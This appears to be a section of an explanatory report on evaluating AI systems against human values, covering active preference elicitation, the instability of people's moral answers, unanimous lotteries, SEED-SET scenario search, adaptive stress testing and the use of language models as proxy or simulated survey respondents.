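In active learning, software chooses each question based on earlier answers, which should take fewer questions than showing people random pairs. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) doubted that this always holds for moral preferences, and tested it on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. In the basic setup, each simulated person gave a fixed weight to each of 3 to 15 features and chose the case in each pair with the higher weighted total. The researchers asked each one between 5 and 50 questions, fitted weights to the answers, and used those weights to predict choices on 1,000 new pairs. They ran each test on 50 simulated people.

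They compared random questions with two active methods. One chose the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate, and the other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair with the highest expected information gain. While preferences stayed fixed, both active methods predicted choices better than random questions did. The researchers then changed the simulated people in ways that psychologists have observed in real people.

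| Change | Where active questions still helped | Where the gain disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences shift partway through | Five features: the Bayesian method often overtook random questions within 10 to 20 answers | Ten features and a shift after 20 or 30 answers: often no better than random, or worse |
| People follow if-then rules instead of weights | Many features: slightly better after 30 answers | Few features: no better, or worse |
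| The weight of one feature depends on another | Few such links | Many such links |
| People use features missing from the fitted model | Few missing | Many missing |
| Each answer contains random error | The Bayesian method, even with a lot of error | The near-tie method, with a lot of error |
| The weights vary from question to question | Very little variation | Nearly every level tested |

Active learning recovers slowly from a shift in what a person values because it bases new questions on old answers. If a person at first considers ten features of a kidney patient and later only how many children the patient has, the software keeps asking about pairs that were informative under the old weights. Randomly chosen questions don't have this problem. Active learning also chooses the pairs that would best determine the fitted model's weights, so if the model has the wrong form, those pairs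 may reveal little about rules it can't represent.

Keswani and colleagues suggest some repairs, such as giving less weight to early answers or allowing features to interact. Most repairs require the evaluator to know in advance which problem to expect. An easier precaution is to choose some questions at random and check how well the model predicts the answers. If it predicts them badly, the evaluator at least knows something is wrong.

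### How stable real answers are

Experiments with real people suggest that these problems are common. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their larger study had 52 participants who answered at least 300 questions. Participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy repeated pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three repeated pairs that divided the group. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

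This instability is large enough to affect the budget. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.42 bits of information, and identifying the correct one of eight equally likely limits takes at least seven answers on average. If asked the same question twice, that person will give different answers about 24% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why participants changed their answers. On one of the divisive pairs, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority, as the probit model predicts. Boerstler and colleagues note that this creates a difficulty, because people's answers are least stable on close cases, which are the most informative about how they decide.

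They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Models of the same person on different days agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models fitted to answers from a perfectly consistent artificial rule agreed on just 89% of pairs.

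In the 2025 kidney study of over 400 people, Keswani and colleagues found that instability varied widely between participants. They split the group at the median on how often a person repeated an answer and on how well models of the person's different sessions agreed. 147 people were in the stable half on both measures, and 153 were in the unstable half on both. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For that group, errors also grew as more questions passed since training, and the increase was significant in three of four tests.

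Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, either from fatigue or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Interviews are better than choices at distinguishing these explanations. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a participant who had decided that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter. While reasoning aloud about one pair of patients, the participant began to treat working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A survey would have recorded this change only as an inconsistency. Three others changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant, and two had no clear or consistent strategy.

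With a small budget, an evaluator could repeat about five comparisons within a session and again a week later. Changes in a person's answers within the session are probably mostly noise, but if a change persists a week later, it is worth asking the person why.

### Several stakeholders

Pooling many people's answers smooths out individual noise but can hide a group's objection. Suppose 70 residents always prefer a cheap plan and 30 always prefer one that protects the poorest district. An evaluator who fits a single utility function to all their answers will estimate that each resident has a 70% chance of choosing the cheap plan. The estimate would be the same if all 100 residents mildly preferred the cheap plan and chose it seven times out of ten. The pooled model treats the firm objection of 30 people as random error. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two cases, because nobody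 would change their answer in the first and about 42% would in the second.

Fitting a separate utility for each person avoids this mistake, but averaging those utilities can still hide an objection. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives an example with three options and three stakeholders, here called Ann, Ben and Cara. Each rejects any option that falls below their own minimum utility.

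| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cara | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.57 | |

Option Y has the highest average utility, but Cara rejects it, and at least one person rejects X and at least one rejects Z. All three people would accept a lottery that gives X a 25% chance, Y 60% and Z 15%. Its expected utility is 0.64 for Ann, 0.725 for Ben and 0.32 for Cara. The average is 0.56, lower than Y's, because the lottery has to meet everyone's minimum. Such a lottery can be practical with software, since a company can send fixed shares of its traffic to different models.

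The method in this paper, released in April 2026, finds such a lottery using only people's answers about whether they would accept a given lottery. Nobody has to state a utility or a minimum. The answers provide the absolute standard that comparisons lack.

To learn what Cara accepts, the evaluator first asks about each option alone. She rejects Y and accepts Z, so there is a lottery between them that she only just accepts. The evaluator finds it by repeatedly halving the range, asking about a 50% chance of Z, then 25%, and so on, until the turning point is found at 12.5%. With three options, two turning points are enough to work out every lottery she would accept. If all utilities and minimums are multiples of 0.1, each turning point takes about seven questions, so Cara answers about 17 in total. Making the steps ten times finer only doubles the questions per turning point, to about 14.

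The evaluator doesn't need to learn this much about everyone, but can propose a lottery that satisfies all the limits learned so far and ask the remaining stakeholders whether they accept it. When someone refuses, the evaluator learns that person's limits and proposes another lottery. The process ends when everyone accepts, or when no lottery over these options can satisfy all the learned limits, in which case the city would know that it needs new plans.

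For n stakeholders, m options and utilities in steps of ε, the number of questions is at most proportional to

n² + n × m × log(1/ε)

With 100 stakeholders, three options and steps of 0.1, this means at most about 6,750 questions. If the evaluator has to learn only one person's limits, about 216 are enough, so it helps to start with the people most likely to object. A randomized version needs fewer questions when stakeholders greatly outnumber options. Choo and colleagues also prove that any method that is always correct needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

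These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. People must answer every question without error and judge a lottery by its expected utility, although many would struggle to say whether a 12.5% chance of their preferred option is enough. Utilities and minimums must come in steps of known size, because otherwise no finite number of questions would always suffice. Lotteries also raise a moral difficulty, because a patient who accepts a 60% chance of one chatbot and a 40% chance of another may get the one they consider unacceptable.

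Unanimity is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose 100 stakeholders would all accept a lottery, but each mistakenly refuses 1% of the time. All 100 will say yes only 37% of the time. Giving everyone who refuses a second chance to answer raises this to 99%, if the errors are independent. But the kidney participants departed from their usual answers on divisive pairs 14% of the time. If stakeholders mistakenly refused that often, an acceptable lottery would pass only about one time in seven, even with the second chance.

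## Choosing which scenarios to run

For a drone, a robot or a power network, producing a case can cost more than judging it. A resident can compare two plans for the electricity network, for example, only after someone has worked out what each plan would do. The clinic avoided this expense because its conversations were already logged. Suppose each test of a rescue drone takes an engineer two hours at $90 an hour, and judging the result costs $5. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 54 tests, and what the evaluator learns depends heavily on which tests they choose.

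Simulated runs are cheaper, but there may be far too many to run them all. Parashar and colleagues used a standard test network with 30 buses, the points where power lines, generators and customers connect. Each plan for this network specifies which of 20 sites get equipment and limits how much reactive power, which helps keep the voltage steady, each site can supply. The choice of sites alone gives 1,048,576 possible plans. At one second per simulation, running them all would take about 12 days, even with the limits fixed.

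Random selection is a poor way to choose plans because most random plans are alike. If a coin flip decides whether each of 20 sites is equipped, 88% of plans equip between 7 and 13 sites. Suppose eight of the sites serve rural areas, and the evaluator wants to know what happens when a plan equips none of them. Only 1 random plan in 256 does this, so a batch of 100 has a 68% chance of containing no such plan.

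### Stress testing

Aviation engineers have a harder version of this problem, because a mature safety system almost never fails. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

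The simulator advances one second at a time, and chance determines how the pilots fly when they aren't following an instruction. An ordinary simulation draws these chance events at random, but in adaptive stress testing a search algorithm chooses them and receives a score for the result. A near-collision earns a bonus. Otherwise, the score falls by the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, so closer passes score higher than wider ones. Each step also adds the logarithm of its probability to the score, so unlikely maneuvers lower it more. After many attempts, the algorithm concentrates on the opening sequences of events that have scored best.

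The probability of each scenario matters because a search can nearly always force a failure. For example, a simulated car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash. Engineers learn more from the failures that are most likely to happen.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. Some happened when the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. In others, a pilot first moved the opposite way to the instruction, which real pilots rarely do. The search found no near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, but it may have missed some.

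The search steered the pilots toward near-collisions, so the 18% is not an accident rate. Engineers had also run about 6 million random encounters, drawn from the same statistical model of US air traffic, with another version of ACAS X. Near-collisions occurred in about 1.7 per 10,000 of those, about a thousandth of the rate in the search.

To check an update, an evaluator could use a variant that runs the old and new systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the basic method to self-driving cars. It found that guiding the search with a neural network turned up failures that were more likely to occur, and did so with less searching.

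Stress testing requires many runs that each use few resources, and a formula for identifying failures. For aircraft, the formula can use the distance between them, but there is no agreed formula for an unfair distribution of electricity, so people have to help define what to search for.

### Learning preferences during the search

Bayesian optimization improves a design using few trials when each trial is expensive. It fits a model to the results so far, predicts how untried designs would perform, and next tries a design whose predicted performance is good or very uncertain. It normally needs a single number to optimize, but people who care about several outcomes often can't say how to combine them into one.

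Lin and colleagues fit two models, one that predicts a design's outcomes and one that predicts how much a person values them. Their method alternates between running a batch of trials and asking the person to compare pairs of outcomes. The outcomes can be hypothetical, so the person doesn't have to wait for a trial to finish before answering the next question.

To choose a question, the method looks for the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility:

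value of a question = expected value of max(u₁, u₂)

Suppose the evaluator is sure that plan A has a utility of 5. Plan B has an expected utility of 4 with a standard deviation of 3, and plan C has an expected utility of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the question "A or B?" has a value of 5.76 and "A or C?" has a value of 5.04. Plan B has a lower expected utility than C but a much better chance of beating A by a wide margin. Lin and colleagues prove that, if people answer without error, asking the question with the highest value is expected to improve the final choice most. If answers are noisy, the expected improvement from asking that question is at most 0.43λ below what the best question would give with error-free answers, where λ is the noise parameter in the probit model.

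The method also avoids asking about outcomes that no design could produce. A resident may prefer a free network with perfect coverage, but that answer doesn't help the city choose between real plans. In tests, a version that could ask about any combination of outcomes within the known upper and lower limits asked too often about impossible combinations and chose worse designs.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated engineering problems, such as car design, with simulated people who picked the worse option 10% of the time. Each person made 75 comparisons, and each problem allowed 40 to 80 trial designs. The method found better designs than every rival except a search that knew the person's utility function from the start. Asking all 75 questions in one session after the first batch of trials worked about as well as spreading them over three sessions, so the method could suit an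 evaluator who can bring stakeholders together only once.

### How SEED-SET chooses a scenario

SEED-SET applies the same division to ethical testing. Its first model predicts a scenario's objective metrics, and its second predicts the latent utility of those metrics to a stakeholder. Both are Gaussian processes, so each prediction includes an uncertainty estimate.

Splitting the task between two models makes better use of scarce judgments. On the 30-bus network, a single model that went straight from plans to preferences would have to learn how 40 settings affect a stakeholder's choices, with at most one bit of information from each comparison. SEED-SET's preference model has to learn only how the stakeholder weighs four metrics. The other model is trained on simulator data, which requires no human judgment.

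SEED-SET then scores possible pairs of scenarios and runs the pair with the highest total:

score = information about the metrics + expected information about the preferences + expected utility

The information terms use the expected information gain described earlier for choosing questions. The authors' explainer, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, gives the first term for one scenario as

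½ × sum over metrics of ln(1 + σ²/η²)

where σ is the model's uncertainty about a metric and η is the measurement noise. A metric with an uncertainty twice as large as the noise adds 0.80, and one with an uncertainty half as large adds only 0.11. This term sends the search to plans with unfamiliar results. The second term favors pairs for which the stakeholder's answer would teach the preference model most, and the third favors plans that the stakeholder will probably like.

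With invented numbers, the rule might compare three pairs like this:

| Pair of plans | Metrics | Preferences | Utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and well liked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Unusual, with unclear results | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Promising, with a difficult trade-off | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

SEED-SET would run the third pair. It gives the terms equal weight, although information and utility are in different units. Doubling the utilities would leave the third pair narrowly ahead, 2.7 to 2.6, and tripling them would put the first pair ahead, 3.8 to 3.6. The balance between exploring and exploiting therefore depends partly on how the model scales utility.

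### One round on the 30-bus network

Each run starts with 10 comparisons of randomly chosen plans, which provide initial data for both models. The selection rule then selects two new plans, and a power-flow simulator computes four metrics for each. Suppose plan A scores 6.2 for service to rural and under-served areas and costs 9.0, while plan B scores 5.9 and costs 7.5, all in invented units.

A language model, GPT-4o, compares the two sets of metrics in place of a stakeholder. Its instructions are to prefer better service to under-served areas, to prefer the cheaper plan if the service scores are within 0.5 of each other, and to ignore the other two metrics. The scores here differ by 0.3, so it should choose plan B, the cheaper one. SEED-SET then updates its first model with the round's eight measured numbers and its second with GPT-4o's one answer, and proposes another pair.

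The paper's text does not state how many comparisons a full run takes. The plot for one test shows the last 40 scenarios from each run, so each of those runs included at least 40. An evaluator would need the total number of comparisons to work out the cost of replacing GPT-4o with paid stakeholders.

### What the experiments found

Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on simulated systems and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

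| Test | Settings per scenario | Metrics | Scenarios to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus network | 10 | 4 | Good service to under-served areas, then low cost |
| 30-bus network | 40 | 4 | The same |
| Fire-rescue drone | 30, of which 9 matter | 3 | High chemical damage and high risk of fire spreading |
| Traffic routing | 4 | 2 | Long routes close to schools and pedestrians |

In the fire test, the settings control where buildings and trees stand. The drone flies a fixed route and decides whether to spray each building with retardant or keep exploring. In the routing test, the settings are the start and end of a journey.

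On the 30-bus network, SEED-SET found higher-scoring plans than random search did. It also outperformed a single model linking plans directly to preferences, and two methods based on Keswani and colleagues' work on active learning. The single model beat random search on the 5-bus network but failed on the larger one. SEED-SET's lead was small on the 5-bus network, so an evaluator with only a few settings to vary may not need SEED-SET's second model.

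In the main result, the method found up to twice as many optimal test cases as rival methods, with 1.25 times the coverage. The explainer defines an optimal case as one in the top tenth by preference score. Coverage measures how widely the chosen scenarios are spread.

The fire test also compared parts of the selection rule. Expected utility alone scored higher than the two information terms alone, and the complete rule scored only modestly higher than expected utility alone. Most of the gain in score therefore came from pursuing scenarios that already looked good, although the complete rule also covered a wider range of scenarios.

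Parashar and colleagues compared SEED-SET with four variants of Lin and colleagues' method, but only on the 5-bus network. Variants that switched once between learning preferences and running trials did worse. The variant that updated both models after every step followed a similar path to SEED-SET's and settled at a somewhat lower score. Because the comparison didn't include the larger network, where the search is hardest, it's unclear how much choosing scenarios for both purposes at once helps there.

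In another test, researchers asked GPT-4o to balance the interests of a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator. Both operators' concerns initially included cost. When the researchers removed cost from the utility operator's list, the search moved to plans that cost more and gave under-served areas better service. The outcome can therefore depend on which concerns an evaluator lists for each party before any plans are compared.

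### How far to trust the result

The researchers wrote the scoring formulas by hand. For the networks, a plan's score was its service to under-served areas minus half its cost. This formula is close to GPT-4o's instructions but not identical. If plan B's service score were 5.6 instead of 5.9, the gap between the plans' service scores would exceed 0.5 and the instructions would favor plan A. The formula would still favor B, by 1.85 to 1.70.

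No formula could match those instructions exactly, because they can produce a cycle. For example, three plans might have service scores of 6.0, 5.6 and 5.2 and costs of 9, 8 and 7. The second beats the first because it is cheaper and the service is close, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because its service score is 0.8 higher. A latent utility gives each plan a single score, so it can't reproduce this cycle, and the preference model has to treat some of these answers as errors.

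The researchers checked the formula by having GPT-4o compare many sampled outcomes in pairs, then used a rating system from video games to turn the wins into scores. The scores and the formula showed roughly the same trends. This match supports the formula as a summary of GPT-4o's choices, but it doesn't show that residents would choose the same way.

A deeper problem with testing on a known formula is that an evaluator who can write down what a stakeholder wants can search for it directly, without asking anyone. One of the rival methods takes a formula as input, and the researchers gave it the one they used for scoring. They report that it found good scenarios quickly at one setting, though the published comparison used another. A known formula is still a reasonable first test, since it lets researchers measure whether a search has succeeded. SEED-SET is meant for people whose values nobody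 can write down, and MIT News reports that a user study of whether its scenarios help with real decisions is still to come.

The top tenth is also a relative standard. If every possible plan treated the poorest district badly, a tenth of them would still count as optimal. Coverage has a similar weakness in the fire test, where 21 of the 30 settings don't affect the metrics. If the measure includes all 30, a search can raise its coverage just by varying those 21.

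Five runs is also a small sample. The paper's graphs show a band of one standard deviation on either side of the average, but with five runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average is wider, extending about 1.24 standard deviations each way.

"Optimal" meant different things in different tests. In the fire and routing tests, the instructions favored damage and danger, so the search looked for situations that would strain the system. In the network tests, it looked for plans that a stakeholder would like. The search itself placed the equipment, so these tests didn't examine an AI system that allocates electricity unfairly. To find such failures, an evaluator would have to set the search to favor bad outcomes.

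The most serious limit for a real evaluation is that someone has to choose all the metrics in advance. SEED-SET's preference model takes only those metrics as input. If two plans score the same on all four metrics but one leaves a poor district without power whenever a line fails, the model gives them the same utility, and more comparisons won't change that. Residents can't point out the missing metric by answering "1" or "2", though they could in an interview.

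This would make the clinic's chatbot hard to test with SEED-SET. The clinic could describe simulated patients by age, language and symptoms, and the search could vary these. But the clinic would also need a few computed numbers that capture everything its clinicians care about in a conversation. If it had those, it would already have solved much of the problem of judging the advice.

### Estimating how often failures happen

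An evaluator who finds a revealing scenario will want to know how often it occurs. As with the near-collisions, the share found by the search doesn't measure this. Weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability doesn't help with SEED-SET either, because its rule always runs the highest-scoring pair and gives the others no chance of selection in that round.

An evaluator can draw 100,000 realistic scenarios, use the fitted model to predict the metrics of each, and count the predicted failures without running the system again. But the model may be inaccurate in regions that the search rarely sampled, and its errors carry over into the count.

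Saving part of the budget for random runs is safer. With money for 100 runs, an evaluator could spend 80 on the search and draw 20 at random from realistic conditions. If none of the 20 fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. That bound is loose, but the 80 searched runs can't provide one. The random runs also show how well the model predicts ordinary cases.

Both approaches require a description of realistic conditions. Lee and colleagues had a model of air traffic built from a large amount of radar data. A city might have similar records of demand, weather and line faults, and could use them to estimate how often a given plan would fail. It can't use the same method to estimate how often a bad plan would occur, because planners don't choose plans at random.

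### Robots and the cost of changing tasks

Trials on physical robots also take time to set up. Someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, and changing the task may mean rearranging the room or bringing in another robot. Suppose a reset takes 2 minutes and a change of task takes another 20. For three trials on each of ten tasks, setup takes 4 hours if the evaluator finishes each task before starting the next, and 10 hours and 40 minutes if the evaluator changes task after every trial.

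*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reduces this effort by pooling results from related tasks, since a robot that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. Its model predicts the range of results from a description of the task and a label for the robot's control program, called a policy. The model gives extra weight to the verb because descriptions that share a noun, such as "pour the milk" and "pick up the milk", can otherwise look too similar even though the tasks require different skills.

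The method chooses the next trial by dividing its expected information by its cost:

score = information / (λ × switching cost + 1)

Here λ sets how much the switching cost matters. With λ at 1, a trial on a new task with information of 0.8 and a switching cost of 3 scores 0.2. Another trial on the current task with information of 0.3 scores 0.3, so the evaluator should stay with that task. The method picks a trial at random 10% of the time, and runs each chosen trial three times.

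Anwar and colleagues tested this on existing robot results and on simulations, with 29 to 81 tasks and 4 to 11 policies in each dataset. They ran each selection method for 1,500 trials, with three random seeds. Choosing the trials expected to be most informative generally gave better estimates of average performance than choosing at random, for the same evaluation effort. It was only slightly better at predicting the full range of results, which matters to an evaluator worried about occasional severe failures.

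The best way to choose also depended on the dataset. With four or five policies, picking a task and running every policy on it, as experimenters usually do, generally worked better. In the simulations, which had 10 or 11 policies, choosing the task and policy together often gave better estimates of the averages.

The savings matter most early on. The smallest dataset had 116 combinations of task and policy, so 1,500 trials would have been enough to test each about 13 times. An evaluator who could run that many would have little need for predictions. With 60 trials, at least 56 combinations would remain untested, and the evaluator would have to rely on the similarity between tasks to predict their results.

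The researchers replayed recorded or simulated results, so they haven't shown how much time the method saves in a working laboratory. One dataset contained a single result for each combination, so they had to assume how much results would vary across repeated attempts. They also assumed that every attempt at a task takes the same effort, but resetting takes longer after a robot spills the milk than after it pours it successfully.

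## Using language models in place of people

GPT-4o, rather than residents, made every comparison between plans in SEED-SET's network tests. It served as a proxy respondent, a language model that answers in place of a stakeholder. A proxy respondent can apply a criterion that a stakeholder has written down, or it can predict what people would say. Evaluators can check the first kind of answer against the criterion, but to check a prediction, they have to ask some of those people.

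### Applying a written rule

Parashar and colleagues used a proxy because stakeholders can make only so many comparisons and unbiased experts are costly and hard to find in little-studied fields. Parashar also told MIT News that people tire and become inconsistent when they judge hundreds or thousands of scenarios. A model answers in seconds, so the search can continue without waiting for a resident. At the token prices assumed earlier, each comparison would cost less than a cent.

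In the fire-rescue experiment, the rule favored scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of fire spreading. To test how much the details of the proxy mattered, the researchers varied the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), the wording of the instructions, and the model. One rewording made the task description vague, and another made the rule vague.

| What varied | Average score | Standard deviation |
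|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4o, temperature 0, original wording) | 5.23 | 0.56 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 5.40 | 0.58 |
| Wording, three versions | 5.26 | 0.57 |
| Model: GPT-4o, o3 or o3-mini | 5.37 | 0.56 |

The largest difference, 0.17, is less than a third of the standard deviation. The score adds chemical damage and spread risk, so all the versions led the search to similarly dangerous scenarios. This is good evidence that the models followed the rule consistently, but not that people would agree with their choices. If residents cared more about a burning gas station than about toxic retardant, every version would have been wrong in the same way.

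The scores also measure where the search ended up, which could hide individual mistakes. A proxy that misapplied the rule in one comparison out of ten might still lead the search to the same kind of scenario. A more direct test would be to write the rule as a short program, run it on 200 pairs and count how often the model's answers differ from the program's.

A model is more useful when the criterion is written in ordinary language and no short program could apply it, but the model may then have to make value judgments itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a fair compromise between four parties, they listed each party's concerns without saying how to weigh them, so GPT-4o had to decide how much extra cost better coverage was worth. The four parties could check its decisions by reviewing 20 of them and marking any they would have made differently.

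Parashar and colleagues made one comparison with data from real people, using records of trips between Sydney and Melbourne. They showed the model the details of 12 travelers, then asked which of two simulated travelers was more likely to prefer flying. These are the averages for the cases it chose and for the real air travelers:

| | Real air travelers | Cases the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |
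| Travel time | 125 | 115 |
| Waiting time | 47 | 87 |
| Overall cost | 114 | 153 |
| Household income | 42 | 63 |

The developers blame the mismatch in waiting times on their simulator, which produced long waits more often than the real data did. They say it also failed to reproduce the skew in real incomes. If so, we can learn little about the model from this test, because it could choose only from the cases it was given. The match in party size may also come from the simulator, since party size was one of its settings. A better test would have been to hide some real travelers' choices and ask the model to predict them. Besides the planned user study, the developers recommend continuing to check that the proxy's judgments match human values.

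### Predicting what people would say

Simulated respondents are most appealing where real ones are scarce. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) notes that a single round of a major US survey panel includes about 30 Black Republicans. A language model can simulate a thousand for the price of the computing. Models can also answer questions that would distress real participants. Pollsters disagree about whether using simulated respondents is acceptable. Pew Research Center interviews only real people, citing ethical and scientific concerns.

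One way to judge a simulation is to ask how many real respondents would be equally accurate. Suppose 60% of patients would accept a chatbot's blunt advice about weight. One random patient's yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. If a model's predictions on such questions are typically off by 10 percentage points, its average squared error is 0.01, and

worth in respondents = variance of one person's answer / model's average squared error = 0.24 / 0.01 = 24

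*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 16 models and 961 questions from seven survey programs. The models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked highest. The paper then tested the models on 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, which they could not have seen in training. On these questions the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents, partly because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models predict better.

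These savings are small. If the clinic pays patients $10 each to answer a survey, a model worth 23 respondents saves it $230, regardless of the number of questions. If interviews with a hard-to-reach group might cost $200 each, replacing 23 of them would save $4,600. But even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on the survey programs that covered populations with little online presence.

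Generating more simulated answers doesn't correct a model's bias. If 40% of people would say yes but the model says yes 60% of the time, 1,000 simulated answers give a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%, which excludes the true figure. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) avoid this false precision by simulating answers to questions with known human results. They find the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still usually contain the human result, and use that number for similar new questions. By their measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on American opinion questions. None of the eight models they tested was worth much more than 20 people at predicting whether students would get a math question right.

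Predicting individuals is harder still. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale.

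| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Compared with demographics alone, the 500 answers made the twins slightly better at ranking people but hardly more accurate. The twins' averages differed from the real ones by 0.35 standard deviations, an error Peng and colleagues equate to that of a sample of about 10 people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

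The twins' answers showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did, and less concern about the intrusiveness of targeted online advertising. An evaluator who asked such twins whether an AI system treats people acceptably might therefore get answers that are too favorable.

### What defenders say

Supporters point to better results in an earlier study, where twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues reply that the data are not public and that the interviews may have covered topics similar to the test questions. Models may also have memorized results from this survey, since Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the survey's questions but at most 79 on any other program's. But memorization can't explain every success.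 *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

A more modest defense is that simulations can help researchers choose which questions to ask real people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this with an annual survey of Baltimore and its suburbs. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and past answers of 1,271 residents and had it predict their answers to 22 new questions. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered the questions, and compared them with the answers of 1,161 real residents.

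The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (correlation 0.71). It also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) and Black from White residents (0.68). It failed for conservatives and liberals (0.08), but these groups differed so little that even two random halves of the real sample agreed only weakly on the ranking (0.35). A version of the model trained on the 2024 survey reached 0.54.

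Even when the rankings are good, errors on single questions can be large. The simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had. It also predicted that Black residents kept windows open for a much shorter time than White residents, while the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. Bafna and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to screen questions and getting the estimates from human respondents. The clinic could use a model in the same way, to drop questions that nearly all patients would answer alike.

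### How models flatten groups

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that two features of training could make models poor at representing groups. Online text rarely identifies its author's background, so text that mentions a group may well come from people outside it. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favors a group's typical view over its less common ones.

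One study compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants wrote as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the imitations than to what members of the group wrote. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

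The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. Raising the temperature made the answers nonsensical before they became as varied as people's. These models date from 2023, but the problem has persisted. The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the Baltimore simulation had a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 in the real data.

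Flattening can hide the people an evaluation is meant to find. If three in ten of the clinic's second-language patients can't follow its dosage instructions, a model that always gives the group's most typical answer would produce results suggesting that the instructions are clear to everyone.

Language models also have difficulty standing in for people who belong to two groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared eight models with real answers from 15 rounds of Pew's panel. In the real answers, the two groups' differences from the average nearly added together. For example, if support for a policy is 10 points above average among Black respondents and 20 points below average among Republicans, it would be about 10 points below average among Black Republicans. A model that considered only party would predict 20 points below average.

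To test whether models ignore one of two identities, the researchers compared a model's errors for a pair of identities with its errors for each identity alone. In 75% to 82% of cases, one identity explained the errors better than the sum of both. Some of these cases would occur by chance even if a model combined both identities. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 78%. It would have been about 40% if the model had combined both identities and 84% if it had ignored one completely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar raw figures, and telling models to consider both identities didn't help. The models tended to ignore race and religion, the characteristics that most affected real opinions in these surveys.

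The survey answers date from 2017 to 2021 and come only from the United States, so the pattern may differ in other periods or countries. The finding is still evidence against using simulations for small, overlapping groups, where evaluators would most like to use them.

### Why errors go unnoticed in small groups

As with machine judges, an accurate average can hide a large error for a small group. If a group makes up 1% of patients and the prediction for it is off by 40 points, the overall average moves by only 0.4 points.

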